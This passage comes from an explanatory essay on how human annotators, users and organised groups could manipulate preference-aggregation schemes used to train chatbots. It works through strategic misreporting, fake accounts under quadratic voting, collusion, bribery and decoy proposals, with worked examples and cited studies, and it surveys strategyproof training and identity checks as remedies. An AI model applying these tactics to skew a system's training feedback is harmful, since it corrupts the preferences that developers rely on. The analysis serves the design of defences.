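In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. For both versions of the dataset, they preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time. When Hitzig and colleagues combined everyone's rankings into one, the full version matched the order of 75 per cent of pairs and the short version 76 per cent. The combined ranking averages the positions people gave each response, counting everyone equally, so it would barely reflect a loss that falls heavily on a few of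 them. The similar percentages therefore don't show that the short version loses nothing important.

Hitzig and colleagues used the scores only to compare existing models. Their data would allow a more direct test of intensity weights. A developer could train one chatbot on the average ratings and another on their signs alone, then ask the people who gave the strongest minority ratings which chatbot served them better.

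## How can each scheme be manipulated?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the 100 students report their preferences honestly. But a student who knows how the developer will use the answers can sometimes get a chatbot they like better by lying, and which lie helps most depends on the scheme.

### What the impossibility theorems say

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that voting rules can't entirely prevent manipulation. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may have any preferences, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or some voter in some situation can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

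Asking for intensities doesn't prevent manipulation. Gibbard's theorem also covers procedures that accept ratings, prices or credits. Unless there is a dictator or only two possible outcomes, a person's best report sometimes depends on what other people report, so reporting honestly isn't always best.

The theorems don't imply that lying is common or easy. A liar has to guess roughly how other people will answer, and a wrong guess can backfire. One exception to the theorems is majority rule with only two options, which is strategyproof because nobody can gain by voting for the option they like less. Comparisons between two responses can still be manipulated, because a reward model pools the comparisons, so a label on one pair can change the ranking of others. When the options lie on a line, such as response length, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal, choosing the median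 ideal is also strategyproof. Someone who wants a shorter response than the median can't lower the median by asking for an even shorter one.

### Who has a reason to lie?

Paid labellers usually have little stake in how the chatbot turns out. They mainly want to finish quickly and keep getting work. If 30 per cent of labels were random clicks, the 80 to 20 vote against mentioning the grant would become 71 to 29, and the lead for leaving it out would fall from 1.39 to 0.90. Random clicking shrinks the lead but doesn't reverse it, though a shared habit, such as always picking the longer response, could.

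Users have more at stake, and organised groups may have more still. A private lender could profit considerably if the chatbot stopped mentioning grants, and the twenty users who want it to preach their creed would presumably go to some trouble to influence it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labellers together, but they need different remedies. A small bonus may persuade a bored labeller to read both responses, but it won't persuade a lender to report its preferences honestly.

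### Burying a rival under equal weights

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under equal-weight training, as under the Borda count, people can gain by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last. In the earlier worked example, B won when 60 people ranked four responses A, B, C, D and the other 40 ranked them B, C, D, A. The 60 can try to defeat B by ranking it last, even though it is their second choice.

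| Reports from the 60 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A, B, C, D | 180 | 240 | 140 | 40 |
| All report A, C, D, B | 180 | 120 | 200 | 100 |
| Half report A, C, D, B and half A, D, C, B | 180 | 120 | 170 | 130 |

If they all tell the same lie, C wins, which they like less than B. A wins only if they divide the lie among themselves. The 40 can then retaliate by ranking C first. C wins with 210 points, and everybody ends up with a response they like less than B.

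This would be hard in an ordinary dataset, where an annotator sees a few pairs and doesn't know which responses are close rivals. It would be much easier in a vote on a published list of principles for a constitution.

Submitting extra labels takes less cunning. Giving every annotator the same total weight stops this from working, until somebody opens a second account.

### Ratings drift to the extremes

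Suppose each student rates their stake in the grant from 1 to 10, and the rating sets the weight of their vote. If everyone rates honestly, the totals are 200 for mentioning the grant and 80 against. A richer student who reports 10 instead of 1 adds 9 to the total against, so if 14 of them do this, the side against wins by 206 to 200. If everyone reports 10, the totals are 800 against and 200 for, and the ratings contain no more information than an unweighted vote.

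The results may be worse when only some annotators have learned to exaggerate than when all or none have, because those who answer honestly lose influence. Confidence labels have the same problem if annotators know that "certain" carries more weight than "fairly sure".

Wojtowicz and colleagues stop exaggeration by ignoring how strong each reported preference is. They prove that deciding every query by a separate yes-or-no vote is strategyproof, provided that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the response and that an extra vote for an option never hurts it. They also show that any strategyproof method in effect offers each person a menu of possible chatbots that depends only on other people's reports, then gives them their favourite. Ratings are not strategyproof because, when the totals are close, a richer student's menu includes a chatbot that leaves out the grant,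 but an honest rating of 1 may not be enough to select it.

### Prices that nobody has to pay

People exaggerating on a rating scale can't go above 10, but they can name any price if they don't have to pay it. The students' honest prices totalled $80 against mentioning the grant and $40 in favour. One poorer student could reverse the result by writing $43 instead of $2, and one richer student could reverse it again by writing $1,000.

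Dividing each person's prices by their standard deviation removes the benefit of writing large numbers everywhere, but it rewards people for hiding their other preferences. A richer student who honestly offers $1 on the grant and $9 on essay feedback has a scaled price of 0.16 on the grant. The student could raise it to 1.41 by offering nothing on essay feedback. If six richer students did this, they would defeat the grant, which wins by 20 to 12.5 when everyone is honest.

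Collecting the money restrains exaggeration but introduces the wealth bias described earlier. It can also encourage understatement. If each winner has to pay the price they named, people will name too little and hope that others pay. A well-known solution is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each person for the loss that their report causes everyone else. Suppose a poorer student who values the grant at $2 claims that it is worth $1,000. The other students' prices add up to $80 against and $38 in favour, so the claim changes the result and the student has to pay the $42 difference.

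But if two poorer students make the same claim, either claim would be enough on its own, so neither student changes the result and neither pays. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, considers this sensitivity to collusion one of the mechanism's main practical weaknesses and argues that quadratic voting is harder to exploit.

### Fake accounts under quadratic voting

Quadratic prices make votes cheaper when they are spread across several people. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten people can cast one vote each for 10 credits in total. In general, one person pays $m^2$ credits for $m$ votes, while $m$ people buying one vote each pay $m$ credits in total.

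Someone with several accounts can get the same discount alone. If a voter splits a budget of $B$ credits among $m$ accounts, the votes add up to

$$m\sqrt{\frac{B}{m}} = \sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{B}$$

If every fake account comes with its own budget, the votes are multiplied by $m$.

| Accounts controlled by one person | Votes on one issue |
|---|---|
| One, with 100 credits | 10 |
| Nine, sharing 100 credits | 30 |
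| Nine, with 100 credits each | 90 |

On the 25-issue ballot, the option to mention the grant won by 180 votes to 160. Three fully funded fake accounts would defeat it, because each can cast 10 votes on that issue. An honest richer student who spreads credits over the whole ballot casts only 2. Fake accounts can also distort a headcount, but each one counts for no more than an honest user.

Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, study the version in which people split what they own. On a public blockchain anyone can open accounts, known as wallets, but creating each wallet and voting with it costs a small amount, $c$. A wallet with $x$ tokens casts $\sqrt{x}$ votes and uses up $x + c$ tokens. The number of votes per token is highest when $x = c$, which gives

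$$\text{votes per token} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{c}}$$

Someone with ten times as many tokens can therefore buy ten times as many votes, so the square root no longer limits the influence of the rich. Higher fees reduce the number of votes per token, but votes remain proportional to tokens.

Bennett and colleagues then took 50 past votes at five blockchain organisations and estimated what an attacker would have had to pay to match all the votes cast. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, the average was about $303 million under one token, one vote. Under quadratic voting it was about $75,000, if the attacker split the tokens among many wallets. In a single wallet, the same $75,000 would have bought 0.38 per cent of the votes needed. These estimates assume that nobody checks identities and that other voters don't react. A developer who gives 100 free credits to every new email address would be even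 more vulnerable, because an attacker wouldn't need to buy tokens.

### Collusion and vote trading

Real people can also save credits by coordinating their votes. Georgescu and colleagues describe five voters who cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on a proposal, spending 157 credits for a net total of 3 votes. If they agree to cancel their opposing votes, two of them can produce the same total by casting 2 votes and 1 vote, which uses 5 credits. The group can then use the other 152 credits elsewhere, at the expense of voters outside the deal.

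People who care about different issues can trade votes. Suppose one student cares only about the grant and another only about essay feedback. Alone, each casts 10 votes on their own issue. If both instead put 50 credits on each issue, each issue gets 14.1 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* derives this gain, a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, for any two such voters.

Such trades aren't always objectionable. One contributor to *quadratic voting and collusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that an open alliance between a trade union and the American civil rights movement was not collusion, since it deceived nobody. But trading favours people who are organised over people who have a lot at stake. Twenty believers who meet every week can arrange a deal more easily than twenty poorer students who have never met. The blog post *Collusion In Quadratic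 Voting* similarly objects that the rule gives more weight to the ability to form large blocs. One reader replies that steeper prices make collusion even more tempting, and that one person, one vote has the steepest prices of all.

Weyl used California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage to estimate how large a conspiracy would have to be when voters pay with money. If nobody suspected anything, three to seven of the most extreme voters might do serious damage. If some members would rather let the others pay, the group would need nearly 100 people. If the public expected a conspiracy, ordinary voters would buy more votes to resist it, and it would take roughly a thousand conspirators to reduce welfare much. Weyl calls these arguments heuristic and doesn't prove them rigorously. They are also less reassuring for voice credits, because voters with fixed budgets can resist on one issue only by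 giving up votes on others, and for ballots on an AI's principles, which may have a thousand voters in total.

Outsiders can buy votes too. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) argues that quadratic voting may make bribery cheaper, since it increases the power of small accounts, whose owners may accept smaller bribes. A lender would need 900 credits to cast 30 votes from one account, but it could get the same 30 votes by paying three users to spend their 100 credits on 10 votes each.

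As the main defence against bribery, Georgescu and colleagues recommend a ballot so secret that voters can't prove how they voted, because a briber won't pay for a promise that can't be checked. Such secrecy conflicts with letting outsiders check the count. If a developer publishes all the ballots without names, a briber can ask for an unusual pattern of small votes on minor issues and look for it afterwards.

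### Safe issues and decoys

A voter who knows how others will vote can gain an advantage without colluding with anyone. Suppose everyone can see that the outcomes of 21 of the 25 issues are already certain. A richer student who ignores those issues can cast 5 votes against the grant instead of 2. If seven richer students do this and nobody else does, the grant loses by 181 to 180. If everyone does it, the grant loses by 400 to 197, just as it would on a four-issue ballot. Publishing running totals would make this tactic easier.

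Opponents of the grant could also put decoys on the ballot, proposals meant to make the other side waste credits. Suppose they replace three minor issues with proposals such as a ban on discussing scholarships, each of which would make every poorer student 10 units worse off. If those students defend themselves in proportion to their stakes, their votes for the grant fall from 180 to 97. They could ignore the decoys, but then one might pass. In an ordinary vote, they could oppose the decoys without giving up any votes on other issues.

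A developer can make decoys harder to plant by requiring broad support before a proposal reaches the ballot, though this also makes it harder for a small minority to raise an unusual need.

### Test questions and payments for labellers

Test questions with known answers can discourage paid labellers from overstating their confidence, as well as reveal which of them are accurate. Suppose the developer scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and reduces the labeller's bonus by the square of the gap between that score and the stated confidence. A labeller who is really 70 per cent sure loses 0.21 on average by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

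No such check exists for matters of taste. A simple substitute, output agreement, pays two annotators when their answers match. This gives people a reason to read the question, but also to hide unusual opinions. In the grant example, a poorer student would match another randomly chosen student 19 per cent of the time by answering honestly and 81 per cent of the time by lying.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, puts people with minority opinions at less of a disadvantage. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 20 per cent want the chatbot to mention the grant but the average prediction was 10 per cent, that answer scores ln(20/10) = 0.69, while the majority's answer scores ln(80/90) = −0.12. People can expect to score best by answering honestly because they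 tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, so they expect others to underestimate how common it is. The theory requires many respondents who start from similar beliefs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* suggests both methods for preference data, but neither method measures how strongly people feel.

Developers have less control over unpaid users than over paid annotators. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using known differences in quality between models to filter and weight the judgments of unvetted users. This seems a sensible way to detect careless clicking, but a manipulator could answer most comparisons well and lie only about the topic they want to influence.

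### Strategyproof training and what it costs

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) look for a training method that removes the incentive to lie without using payments. They begin with two annotators. Suppose one cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If the developer adds the two annotators' rewards, A wins 1 to 0.75.

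Now the first annotator pretends to hate warmth by always choosing the colder response. The total for A falls to 0.5, so B wins. This raises the liar's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other annotator's to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, because the liar appears to be the worst-off person whenever the chatbot gives response A.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with $k$ annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the achievable welfare. Suppose a method always chooses the favourite response of the same one of 100 annotators. That response might be worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to anyone else, while another response is worth nearly 1 to all 100. The method would then deliver about 1 per cent of the achievable welfare. The bound describes the worst case over all possible preferences,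 so it doesn't predict the loss in an ordinary dataset.

They avoid the worst case by assuming that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can adjust each feature of the chatbot's behaviour independently. Their method estimates every annotator's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the chatbot cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Exaggeration is nearly useless, since moving a weight from 1 to 100 on the same side of the median doesn't change the median. The most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator, so halving the gain takes four times as many comparisons. The independence assumption is hard to satisfy for a chatbot, because its answers can hardly become more detailed without also becoming longer.

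The method also discards the information that intensity weights are meant to use. If the 80 richer students each give a weight of −1 to mentioning the grant and the 20 poorer students each give it 10, the average is 1.2 but the median is −1, so the chatbot leaves the grant out. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that welfare approaches the best achievable level as the number of annotators grows, because the median settles close to the average. This holds when opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, but in the grant example the median would stay at −1 even with a million students in the same proportions.

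### Identity checks and penalties for voting alike

Limiting each person to one account would stop people from gaining influence through fake accounts. Bennett and colleagues review systems for enforcing this limit, which use eye scans, social connections or collections of online credentials. These systems exclude people who can't or won't enrol and can invade privacy, and attackers can buy or forge credentials when enough money is at stake. A developer who recruits a fixed panel through a survey company avoids many of these problems, but gives up open participation.

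Another approach is to tolerate some fake voters and make change harder. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues in which overturning the status quo takes a supermajority. If a share $s$ of the votes may be fake, a proposal needs more than $(1+s)/2$ of all votes, so it can't pass without at least half of the genuine ones. With 10 per cent fakes, the threshold is 55 per cent. If the genuine voters all agree, they can still reach the threshold on their own as long as fakes make up less than a third of the vote.

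Under quadratic voting, fake accounts would quickly use up that margin. If a tenth of the accounts were fake and each put 10 votes on an issue where honest users cast 2, the fakes would have 36 per cent of the votes. A supermajority rule also makes the chatbot's current behaviour harder to change, so it does little to help a minority that the chatbot already serves badly.

Developers could instead give less weight to people who vote alike. *New Online Communities* (2023) proposes detecting fake identities from patterns in a voting network, and mentions work by Miller, Weyl and Erichsen on discounting collusion according to group membership. But people with the same need also vote alike. If a developer treated the 20 poorer students as one voter with pooled credits, their 180 votes for the grant would shrink to 40, and the grant would lose to the other side's 160. Pooling the richer students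 too would cut their votes to 18, and the grant would win again. Developers can't tell from the votes alone whether the poorer students are colluding, are fake accounts, or just need help paying for college.

### What evidence is there of actual manipulation?

Much of the case against these schemes is theoretical. Siththaranjan and colleagues take the incentive to misreport from the literature on voting, and Kleine Buening and colleagues construct their examples mathematically. Neither argument shows how many annotators would work out how to gain by misreporting, or how many would bother to do it. A developer could test this by explaining the weights to half of a group of annotators and comparing their ratings with the other half's.

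The Inclusive.AI experiments are a poor guide to manipulation because their participants had little to gain from cheating in a small research vote. The Californians who too often put all their weight on one proposition may have been trying to get more influence, but they may just as easily have been making a mistake.

Attackers have targeted votes at blockchain organisations, though these were ordinary token votes involving money rather than AI training. Bennett and colleagues describe a May 2023 attack on Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. The attacker copied an earlier proposal, hid malicious code in it, and drained funds after it passed. In November 2023, somebody accumulated enough tokens to threaten control of another organisation, Indexed Finance, which destroyed its own treasury in defence. On average, holders vote with only about 5 per cent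 of the tokens in circulation, so an attacker has far fewer votes to beat than the size of the membership suggests. An open vote on a chatbot's principles could easily have the same weakness if most users ignored it.
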